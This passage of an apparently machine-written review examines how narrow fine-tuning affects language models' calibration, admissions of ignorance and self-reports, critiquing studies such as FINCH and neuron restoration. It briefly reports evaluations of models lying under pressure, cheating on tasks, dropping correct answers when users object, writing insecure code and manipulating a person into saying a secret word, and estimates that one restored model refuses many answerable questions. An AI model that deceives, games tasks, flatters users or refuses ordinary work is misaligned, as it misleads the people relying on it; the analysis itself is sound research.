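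The upward drift follows from the loss, because each training step makes the target text and text that resembles it more probable. As training went on, average token probability rose for most test answers, whether or not the answers improved. A high score may therefore mean that an answer resembles the training data, which is only loosely related to whether it is right. The study found small but significant positive links between BART's confidence and a question's similarity to the training set, on both SQuAD and mathematics. However, BART showed no such link on translation, and the relationship was mostly negative for Flan-T5, so similarity to the training data can't be the whole explanation.

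A further analysis examined pairs of answers that were ranked correctly by confidence in one epoch and wrongly in the next. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and mathematics, most of these pairs included an answer whose quality had not changed but whose confidence had moved in the wrong direction. In some epochs, more than 99% of the pairs included such an answer.

#### The less certain result for agreement scores

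To measure agreement, the study ran each model three times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and compared the wording of the outputs. By this measure, BART and Flan-T5 drifted towards relative underconfidence. On translation, 54% of BART's answers moved that way and 6% moved towards overconfidence, compared with 61% and 5% for Flan-T5. The larger models, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed little drift in either direction, and their confidence changed in step with quality on at least 89% of answers.

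The study gives no mechanism for this. A tuned model may produce several good wordings of a translation, which a comparison of wording counts as disagreement. The result could also come from the direction of the score, because the formula gives higher values when the outputs disagree more. If the analysis didn't reverse the score, a fall in "confidence" is a rise in agreement, and a "relatively underconfident" answer is one that improved while the model became more consistent. The study doesn't report whether the score was reversed, so the finding is a poor reason to prefer agreement scores over probability scores.

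Agreement scores are also informative only if a model's samples can vary. If training makes every sample the same, wrong answers get the same perfect score as right ones. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, earlier work by Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect in broad training on human preferences, rather than narrow fine-tuning, where models came to neglect alternative answers that might have been correct.

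#### Picking out correct answers

The study ended with a practical test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It tuned each model on part of the set, then measured how well confidence identified correct answers in the rest. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases.

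This count has the same problem with direction. For BART, AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.639 with token probability and fell from 0.454 to 0.330 with entropy, which counts as one gain and one loss. But low entropy means high certainty, so the entropy scores need to be reversed. They then rise from 0.546 to 0.670, which means both measures improved. The overall weakness of the scores may be the more useful lesson. Many stayed near 0.5 before and after training, and a reviewer who used them to choose which answers to check would have done little better than picking at random.

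### Stated confidence after a model learns new facts

There is much less research on stated confidence after narrow fine-tuning. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, though their main aim was to reduce the loss of general abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model then answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and, as the prompt requested, gave its confidence from 0 to 100. Because these questions were unrelated to the training task, the test shows how far a side effect spreads.

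Standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, while the researchers' method, FINCH, raised it by 9.1. Their formula puts confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so a point is presumably a hundredth and the increases are 0.147 and 0.091. LoRA did not reduce the increase, raising the score by 14.9 points.

#### How FINCH sets the learning rate

The *learning rate* determines how far each training step moves the parameters. FINCH makes it smaller when the model is doing badly on the current training examples. The reason is a bound that Prashant and colleagues derive for forgetting, which they define as the increase in loss on old tasks. For a step with learning rate η on a batch of examples with loss L,

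forgetting ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument has two parts. A small step can change the model's predictions on old tasks only about as much as the learning rate times the size of the gradient, the quantity that tells training which way and how strongly to move the parameters. The size of the gradient, in turn, is at most a constant times √L. High-loss batches can therefore do the most damage, and they are most common early in training.

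FINCH keeps the first term steady by setting the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√L. Compared with its value at a loss of 1, the learning rate is half as large at a loss of 4 and twice as large at a loss of 0.25. In practice, the method uses a running average of recent losses and caps the learning rate, which would otherwise grow without limit as the loss approached zero. The training examples and the loss stay the same. Other methods reduce the influence of difficult tokens, but those may be the new names and facts that the model has to learn.

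The bound limits how much forgetting can occur but doesn't predict how much will. The proof also assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one in the experiments. But FINCH worked well for its main purpose. With the invented authors, it reached 83.3% accuracy on the new facts, against 83.5% for standard training. Average performance on four general benchmarks hardly changed, whereas standard training reduced it by 9.6 points. A low constant learning rate limited the drop to 1.5 points, but the model then reached only 65.8% on the new facts.

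#### Whether FINCH protected the confidence or the answers

A model's Brier score can get worse because its stated confidence gets worse or because it gives more wrong answers at the same confidence. Both accuracy and the Brier score changed in these experiments. The table shows changes on TruthfulQA, in points, after training Qwen3-4B on three kinds of data.

| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Brier, standard | Accuracy, FINCH | Brier, FINCH |
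|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented authors | −13.9 | +14.7 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry questions | −5.9 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Instructions in Galician | −7.8 | +6.2 | −4.0 | +3.3 |

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the model always states 95% confidence. Its squared error is then 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so each point of lost accuracy raises the Brier score by 0.9 points. With the invented authors, the 13.9-point fall in accuracy under standard training would account for 12.5 points of the 14.7-point rise in the Brier score. Under FINCH, the fall in accuracy would account for only 2.3 of the 9.1 points.

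By this estimate, FINCH mostly preserved accuracy but did little to keep stated confidence calibrated. About 7 points of its increase remain unexplained, compared with about 2 for standard training. The chemistry results also suggest this, since the Brier score got worse under FINCH but accuracy did not. The calculation is only a guide, because the real confidences must have varied and the researchers may have measured accuracy with a different prompt from the one that asked for confidence. To settle the question, they would need to publish ECE, or at least the average stated confidence, alongside the Brier score.

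Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that FINCH doesn't fully preserve calibration. The three tasks differ in how closely they resemble answer-only fine-tuning, and the author facts are the closest match. The Galician data covered general instructions. The chemistry targets contained solutions written by another model, so the small increase for chemistry can't be taken as typical of training on bare answers. The confidence test covered only one model, with 4 billion parameters.

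### Broad instruction tuning makes overconfidence worse

Most evidence about training and overconfidence comes from *instruction tuning*, the broad training that makes an assistant out of a model that only continues text. It covers many tasks and usually combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning. It is relevant to narrow fine-tuning because most organisations start from a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

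Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, before and after instruction tuning. They first measured computed confidence, taken from the probability of each answer letter. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format used for assistants added another 2.7 points to ECE. Gemma 3 (4B) changed the most, with its ECE rising from 6 to 42 points after tuning and the chat format were combined.

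Stated confidence also got worse. When the prompt asked for a percentage, ECE averaged 0.39 for the original models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. These numbers are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked each model to rate all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that wrote 90% beside every option would have an ECE of 0.65, close to the tuned models' average, since only a quarter of the options are right. Probabilities over the four answer letters can't all be high, because they must sum to 1.

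#### Confidence in the model's own answers

Part of the error depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On average, the models stated confidence 18 points higher when the answer was presented as their own. When they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", the difference was 27 points on the equivalent scale. Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced ECE, by 18 points with percentages and 26 points with phrases.

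An operator could therefore easily try a second prompt that presents the contract model's verdict as a colleague's and asks how likely it is to be right. Whether this helps after answer-only fine-tuning is unknown. The contract model was tuned on many examples of giving verdicts but none of judging them, so it might answer the second prompt with another verdict.

If a narrowly tuned model states 90% confidence in nearly every answer, the cause may be the earlier instruction tuning. Only a comparison with the same assistant before narrow fine-tuning can show what the narrow training added.

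### Signals inside the model and the number it writes

A model whose stated confidence is poor may still hold information about its chances of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to look for that information. They studied general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did no narrow fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether such fine-tuning suppresses the information or erases it.

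One study sampled 50 answers to each question from a model to measure how often it got that question right. The study then trained a probe to predict this rate from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any answer. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction tuning, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state if asked.

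Each probe defines a direction in activation space along which the predicted quantity increases. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so their directions were almost at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles, so the result is best read as a lack of any special connection. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, in case comparing a single pair had missed a connection, and found the sets about as far apart as random ones.

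The confidence and accuracy directions were less aligned when the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence rating together. For this test, the researchers found each direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence or low accuracy from those for high. The two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but it fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem. The prompt in the contract experiment also asked for everything in one response. If this result carries over, an operator might get a more useful score by asking for confidence in a separate request.

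To test whether the confidence direction influences what a model writes, the researchers added or subtracted it during generation, a technique called *steering*. Adding it raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer for each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 36.0 to 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B. The model's parameters didn't change, so the information needed for the improvement must have been available in its activations. Because the probe was trained on questions with known answers, the result shows that someone with labelled data can extract this information, but doesn't show that the model could have used it unaided.

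A direction for stated confidence found in the original version of Llama 3.1-8B still worked in the instruction-tuned version, where subtracting it lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 39%. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to express a signal they still contain. The result supports only part of that claim, since it involved the direction for stated confidence and not the one for accuracy.

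These findings make a loss of stated confidence hard to define for a model tuned on contract verdicts, because the original model never wrote a well-calibrated score that narrow fine-tuning could suppress. Fine-tuning trains the verdict probability directly, so it could strengthen the internal signal of accuracy while the written score stays as uninformative as before. The computed confidence would then be more useful to a reviewer after training, but the number in the model's reply wouldn't reflect the improvement.

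## Admitting ignorance after fine-tuning

Training a model on questions that all have answers can make it less likely to say that it does not know. The strongest direct evidence comes from a study of an assistant tuned on factual questions. The study concludes that the assistant still recognises what it can't answer and has only stopped saying so. That may be right, but the study's main score rewards a model for refusing too often, and the results of both its tests have other possible explanations.

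### How answered questions discourage "I don't know"

Models learn to admit ignorance mostly when developers turn them into assistants. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, asked models ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, which mentioned invented things or rested on false premises. The base model Llama-2 7B declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals barely indicated which questions were unanswerable. The chat version declined 25.5% and 10.1%, respectively. The prompt asked only for a short answer, so these figures describe how the models report ignorance by default.

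Fine-tuning on answered questions works against this habit. Suppose a model can narrow a question down to 20 equally likely one-token answers, and says "I don't know" with probability q. It gives the recorded answer a probability of (1 − q)/20, so its loss is

ln 20 − ln(1 − q)

The loss is 3.91 if the probability of refusing, q, is 0.6 and 3.00 if q is 0. If the model knows the answer, the first term disappears but the second, which depends on q, stays the same. The loss therefore penalises a given probability of refusing equally, whether or not the model knows the answer. Measuring accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a refusal scores zero and a guess is sometimes right.

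### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained unfamiliar facts. The models learned the examples with unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, but as they learned them, their tendency to make things up rose linearly.

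*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises other research that suggests two ways this could happen. Kang and colleagues found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer such questions in training, so it guesses if those training answers were all definite. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

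Only the explanation from Kang and colleagues directly predicts fewer admissions of ignorance. A model could insert a newly learned name in the wrong place and still say "I don't know" as often as before. Counting false answers therefore can't show how much less often a model admits ignorance.

### The case that the model still knows

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured admissions of ignorance directly in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and then tested it on FalseQA, a dataset Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. FalseQA pairs each false-premise question with a similar ordinary one, such as why human blood is colourless and why it is red. After tuning, the model was much less likely to object to false premises.

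The researchers then tested in two ways for suppression, in which the model keeps the knowledge behind a report but stops expressing it. First, they retrained the tuned model on data that included "I don't know" answers, and its honesty score recovered substantially within 60 gradient steps. They also trained probes on the model's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and these worked well in every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the tuned one without adjustment.

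A third result fits suppression less well. The tuned model's FalseQA score fell from 56.5 to 16.2 when the researchers put examples of suitable uncertainty in the prompt, which was their closest test of requested reporting. They think instruction tuning weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. An operator who adds a few such examples may therefore make matters worse. A direct instruction might work better, since *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a carefully written system prompt made models admit uncertainty more often.

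### How the researchers restored neurons

If the knowledge is intact, changing a small part of the model might be enough to restore its admissions of ignorance. Shi, Wang and colleagues call their method for doing this Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, where a "neuron" is one row of a weight matrix. It needs the original model, 128 honesty examples and 128 examples from the new task.

1. *Score each neuron.* The method calculates how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's weights, using the average squared gradient. It does this separately for the honesty examples (s_hon) and the task examples (s_task).
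2. *Rank the neurons.* Each neuron gets a priority of s_hon · log(s_hon/s_task). A neuron that scores 4 on honesty and 1 on the task has a priority of 5.5, while one that scores 4 on both has a priority of zero. The method keeps the top half of the neurons in each matrix.
3. *Choose the matrices.* It measures how far fine-tuning moved the selected neurons, relative to their original size, and keeps the 40% of matrices that moved most. This leaves half of 40%, or 20%, of the parameters.
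4. *Restore.* It sets the chosen neurons back to their values before fine-tuning.
5. *Compensate.* The other neurons still have their tuned values, so the restored ones no longer fit with them. The method adjusts the restored neurons so that each layer's output on the honesty examples is closer to the original model's.

The adjustment for a tuned weight k is

c = (tuned weight − original weight)/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ · H⁻¹:,ₖ

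Here H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how changes in pairs of weights jointly affect the mismatch between the two models' outputs. H⁻¹:,ₖ is column k of the inverse of H. The method sums these adjustments over all the neurons that kept their tuned values.

Compensation matters at least as much as choosing the right neurons. The researchers measured the gap between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, averaged over five question sets. The gap was 31.1 points for the tuned model, 42.6 after the full method, 33.1 with the chosen neurons but no compensation, and 36.3 with randomly chosen neurons plus compensation. This is only limited support for the idea that particular neurons control honesty.

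The method's success is also only weak evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the ability. The method copies a fifth of the weights from the original model, so it could restore an ability that fine-tuning had erased.

### A score that rewards refusing everything

The study's main score is F1 for identifying unanswerable questions, with a refusal counted as a positive. On a balanced set, a model that refuses every question has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is

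2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.667

That is 66.7 on the study's scale of 0 to 100, almost as high as the restored model's 68.3 on FalseQA.

Of the other four sets, NEC has questions about invented animals, foods and the like, and RefuNQ replaces a noun in a real search query with an invented word. KUQ, from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), contains questions without definite answers, such as questions about the future. SelfAware, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), contains similar questions from websites such as Quora. Four of the five sets have almost equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but SelfAware has 2,337 answerable and 1,032 unanswerable ones.

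The table shows results after training on HotpotQA, before and after restoration.

| Question set | F1 if the model refuses everything | F1, tuned → restored | Refusal gap, tuned → restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 66.7 | 56.5 → 68.3 | 23.3 → 17.6 |
| NEC | 66.7 | 35.5 → 71.9 | 13.8 → 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 65.7 | 32.4 → 71.7 | 17.1 → 38.0 |
| KUQ | 66.6 | 68.5 → 82.9 | 50.1 → 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 46.9 | 67.0 → 69.4 | 51.1 → 59.8 |

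On FalseQA, F1 rose while the gap shrank. Refusing every question scores badly only on SelfAware, where F1 rose by just 2.4 points. But the gaps widened on four of the five sets, so the method did more than make the model refuse every question.

#### How often the restored model refused ordinary questions

F1 and the gap together determine the refusal rates. Let u be the rate on unanswerable questions, a the rate on answerable ones and Δ the gap, so that a = u − Δ. On a balanced set,

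F1 = 2u/(u + a + 1), so u = F1 · (1 − Δ)/(2 · (1 − F1))

For the tuned model on FalseQA, this gives u = 0.565 × 0.767/0.870 = 0.50 and a = 0.26. The next table shows the results of the same calculation for every set, adjusted for balance. These are estimates that assume the researchers used the full published sets.

| Question set | Tuned: refuses unanswerable / answerable | Restored: refuses unanswerable / answerable |
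|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 26% | 89% / 71% |
| NEC | 24% / 10% | 82% / 46% |
| RefuNQ | 20% / 3% | 81% / 43% |
| KUQ | 54% / 4% | 92% / 30% |
| SelfAware | 56% / 5% | 93% / 33% |

The restored model recognized far more unanswerable questions, but by this estimate it also refused between 30% and 71% of the ordinary ones. Its accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.3%, compared with 30.7% before restoration), so testing on the training task alone would not have revealed the extra refusals.

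A measure from signal detection theory separates a model's readiness to refuse from its ability to tell the questions apart:

d′ = z(u) − z(a)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Under the theory's assumptions, a model that simply becomes readier to refuse has higher values of u and a but the same d′. After restoration, d′ went from 0.62 to 0.66 on FalseQA, 1.06 to 1.05 on RefuNQ, 1.83 to 1.94 on KUQ and 1.78 to 1.89 on SelfAware. Only NEC shows a large improvement, from 0.57 to 1.01.

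So restoration mostly made the model more willing to refuse and did little to improve its choice of what to refuse, which means the large gains in F1 are not evidence of better judgement. The result is still compatible with suppression, because fine-tuning may have raised the model's threshold for admitting ignorance without changing its judgement, and restoration may then have lowered the threshold too far.

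#### The missing original scores

The study's main results table doesn't include the original model's scores, so readers can't tell from it how much fine-tuning took away. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same original model on FalseQA and KUQ, among other sets, but their results can't replace the missing scores. They focused on the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and they counted caveats and partial answers as abstaining.

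Older assistants give a rough idea of what is normal. On FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ combined, the tuned Llama-3.1 refused about 32% of unanswerable questions and 13% of answerable ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues found almost the same rates, 30.9% and 13.4%, for Llama-2 13B Chat with no narrow fine-tuning. None of their models refused more than 17.5% of answerable questions, whereas the restored model refused about 54%. Although the two studies may have counted refusals differently, the restored model probably refuses much more often than the original did.

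The missing scores also make the study's main claim hard to interpret. Shi, Wang and colleagues say that their method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but calculating that share would require knowing how much was lost. The method raised average F1 by 40% in models tuned on HotpotQA and by 28% in models tuned on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. These gains average 34%, so the 33.25% may be a relative rise in F1 rather than a share of the loss.

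### Whether retraining revived an old habit

Fast recovery suggests suppression only if a model without the old habit would have learned more slowly. Evidence from other models casts doubt on that assumption. Hu and colleagues studied MACAW-11B, a question-answering model that objected to only 8.7% of false premises. After training on 256 pairs of questions, it identified 81.3% of false premises, but it also labelled 23.9% of ordinary questions from another dataset as tricky, compared with none before. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Llama-2 base models began to flag unknowable questions after about 256 examples, while the chat versions needed about 512.

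These models probably had much of the relevant knowledge already. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it said yes, but when they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it said no. Quickly learning to object to such questions can therefore show that a model already had the knowledge to do so, but not that it used to object until fine-tuning stopped it.

Retraining may also just teach a model to refuse more often. In the neuron-restoration study, full retraining on "I don't know" data raised average F1 from 52.0 to 70.6 but widened the refusal gap only from 31.1 to 33.4 points. On FalseQA, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If F1 was the score that recovered within 60 steps, indiscriminate refusals could account for much of the recovery.

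Another baseline mixed "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training itself. The model then refused an estimated 99% of the unanswerable questions in FalseQA and 97% of the answerable ones, but it still answered 29.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly. It seems to have learned to answer questions that look like those in HotpotQA and refuse most others.

The labels in the retraining data may contribute to this. Shi, Wang and colleagues built their data following earlier methods, including one by Cheng and colleagues that treats a question as unanswerable unless the model answers it correctly every time. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) checked that rule on Pythia, whose training data is public, and found that 94.7% of the questions marked unanswerable had answers in the training data. Some of those labels are defensible, because a model may have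 read a fact and still be unable to recall it. But training on labels produced by this rule could easily teach a model to refuse questions it can often answer.

A control with shuffled labels would help separate these explanations. Researchers could retrain one copy of the tuned model on the real data and another on the same questions with the "I don't know" answers assigned at random. If both copies' F1 scores rise equally, retraining has taught a general habit of refusing. If only the first copy becomes better at telling new kinds of questions apart, it is using real knowledge. To show that the habit predates the HotpotQA training, they would also need to give the same training and retraining to a base model that never learned to admit ignorance, and find that the tuned assistant recovers faster.

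### What the probes may be reading

The probe result doesn't depend on refusal rates, so it avoids the problem with F1. But a probe that separates false-premise questions from ordinary ones may be detecting that the question is strange. In one FalseQA pair, the false-premise question is about software developed by Edison and the ordinary one is about software developed by Bill Gates. A model could represent "Edison" and "software" as an unlikely combination without representing that it lacks an answer.

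The design of FalseQA limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Hu and colleagues asked the writers to change as little as possible between the two questions in a pair, so length and phrasing give little away. When they trained models to sort the questions, OPT-350M reached 65% accuracy and MACAW-11B reached 87%, against 50% for guessing. The improvement in larger models suggests the task requires some world knowledge. Still, recognizing a false premise, such as that Edison wrote software, is different from knowing whether one can recall an obscure person's birthplace.

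The original model's probes still work on the tuned model, but this does not establish that the tuned model still represents whether it can answer a question. Light fine-tuning probably leaves many features of a question, including superficial ones, in the same place in the activations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues also argue, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, that when a model makes something up from a strong learned association, its internal processes resemble those of real recall. A probe could then miss the confident mistakes that matter most to a reviewer.

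A better test would use questions of one style that differ only in whether the model has the knowledge. Kusuma and colleagues built a test set close to this for Pythia by searching its training data for the answers to ordinary trivia questions. The set has 10,672 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions. Researchers could tune Pythia on other questions that all have answers, and train a probe on this set before and after tuning. They could also train a simple classifier on only the words of the questions. If the probe clearly beat that classifier and worked as well after tuning as before, the case for suppression would be much stronger.

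Such a test would also be closer to what an operator needs. The tuned model got about 70% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and none of the five honesty sets measures whether it would admit ignorance on those questions.

Suppression is easier to observe in reasoning models because their traces can express uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models tuned for reasoning with the assistants they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The tuned models often gave a definite final answer even when their traces expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't indicate this in their answers. Together, these results show that a model can represent uncertainty, and even express it in its trace, but leave it out of its answer. They don't show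 what answer-only fine-tuning does, because developers train these models to write long traces.

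## Self-reports of learned behaviour and mistakes

Fine-tuning on answers alone can teach a model a behaviour that the training data never describes. Some models can describe such a behaviour with moderate accuracy when asked. General-purpose models are much worse at predicting how they will behave across ordinary situations, and training a model to report on itself can make it claim behaviours it doesn't have.

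### Describing preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used training very close to answer-only fine-tuning. They invented shopping preferences for 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who buys condos and a Thor who buys refrigerators, and trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each attribute i, the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. If oᵢ is an option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale, the character chose the option with the higher score:

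score = Σᵢ ωᵢ · oᵢ

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −40, leaving aside the other attributes. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 32 = 22, while one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26. Macbeth chooses the second because its smaller floor area makes up for its lower ceiling. The training examples contained choices like this one, but not the weights.

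The researchers then had each tuned model make 5,000 new choices and estimated from them the weights it was using. In separate conversations, where the model couldn't see its choices, they asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, which means they account for 29% and 25% of the variation. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

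The test measured the accuracy of reports the models gave when asked. It doesn't show whether training on choices improved or damaged their general ability to self-report, because the original models had no such preferences to describe.

The models were also describing Macbeth and Thor, not themselves. They may have learned facts about these characters from the examples, as a person could by reading 50 of Macbeth's choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were examining their own workings. They suggest that training on the choices may also have made the models tend to report matching weights without any such examination.

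Plunkett and colleagues built their experiment on *Tell me about yourself* by Betley and colleagues (2025), which tested broader tendencies. They summarise it as showing that models trained on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour could then report which tendency they had, although no example named it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model must get a person to say a secret word.

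#### Improving the reports

Plunkett and colleagues also trained the tuned models to report. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 characters and tested it on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the highest value they had found in studies of people, about 0.80.

The training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these characters' preferences weren't random. Common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could guide both a model's choices and its account of them. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

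### A very small adapter is enough

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three kinds of training from *Tell me about yourself* using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, in a single layer. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the percentage of replies that counted as accurate self-description.

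| Training | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Much larger adapter, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One fixed vector, no adapter | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The rank-1 figures come from the best layer in each case, which makes them look slightly better than they should. The comparison also leaves out the original models, so some of these replies might have counted as accurate without any training.

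For the last row, the researchers removed the adapter and added the same vector to the model's activations every time. This worked, which suggests a simple mechanism. A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. The description would then match the behaviour because both have the same cause, and the model would not need to observe itself.

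Bozoukov and colleagues found no general mechanism for self-description. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced accurate self-descriptions in only 10–22% of replies. A model that correctly describes one learned behaviour may therefore be wrong about another. In the contract case, a general bias towards answering "contradicts" might work like adding a fixed vector, but a habit of misreading one kind of clause probably would not.

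### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether general-purpose models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested six small and mid-size models, and tested three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 test subjects.

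Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs under different conditions. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, across school and university subjects. The model first predicts its own rate for each subject, and the researchers correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. They also ask each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

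| What the model saw | Correlation, asked about itself | Correlation, asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the exact questions were shown, the difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general was too small to be reliable. The average of other models' answers about themselves did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour. The average of other models' measured behaviour, which used no self-reports, had a correlation of 0.53.

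The figure of 0.04 partly reflects blanket denials, because Blandfort and Pawar give a score of zero to any set of predictions that is the same for every condition. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. It may have had no information about where it was likely to do so, or it may have had some and not reported it. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, models also predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions.

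A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. On the test of general capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to one model, so there was almost no room to show self-knowledge. In two evaluations of how models follow rules while using tools, most of the variation was specific to one model. When shown the exact questions, the models predicted their behaviour better if asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than if asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21 as predictions of the same behaviour, so this advantage probably isn't self-knowledge.

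Larger models did not do detectably better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, frontier models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher on average, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a modest improvement is possible.

### Why both results can hold

Plunkett and colleagues trained randomly chosen preferences into models, so general knowledge could not help a model report them and an accurate report had to come from the training. Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that models mostly acquired in broad training and that many assistants share. A model can predict these tendencies fairly well from general knowledge of how assistants behave, so it is hard for it to demonstrate any further self-knowledge.

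The questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose, in an invented example, that training makes a model choose 95% of small gambles and 85% of large ones. The output "I take risks" would pass the kind of test that Betley and colleagues used. To do well on Blandfort and Pawar's test, the model must also predict that it gambles more when the stakes are small. If it predicts 90% for both, it scores zero, even though "I take risks" is an accurate description.

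Blandfort and Pawar suggest that rates are hard to report because a rate across many situations isn't present in any one computation. Training can connect a report to a property of a single reply because that property exists in the computation that produces the reply. This explanation would also fit *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models learned to predict properties of their own hypothetical replies better than other models trained on the same data could. *Looking Inward* presents this result as evidence of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar consider the comparison with other models a weaker control than their own, because a second model trained on a limited number of examples may simply imitate the first one poorly.

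A tuned model's self-report therefore deserves more attention from an auditor when it concerns something the recent training probably changed. A statement from the contract model that it never overlooks an exception may just be a typical assistant response.

### Adapters that make models describe themselves

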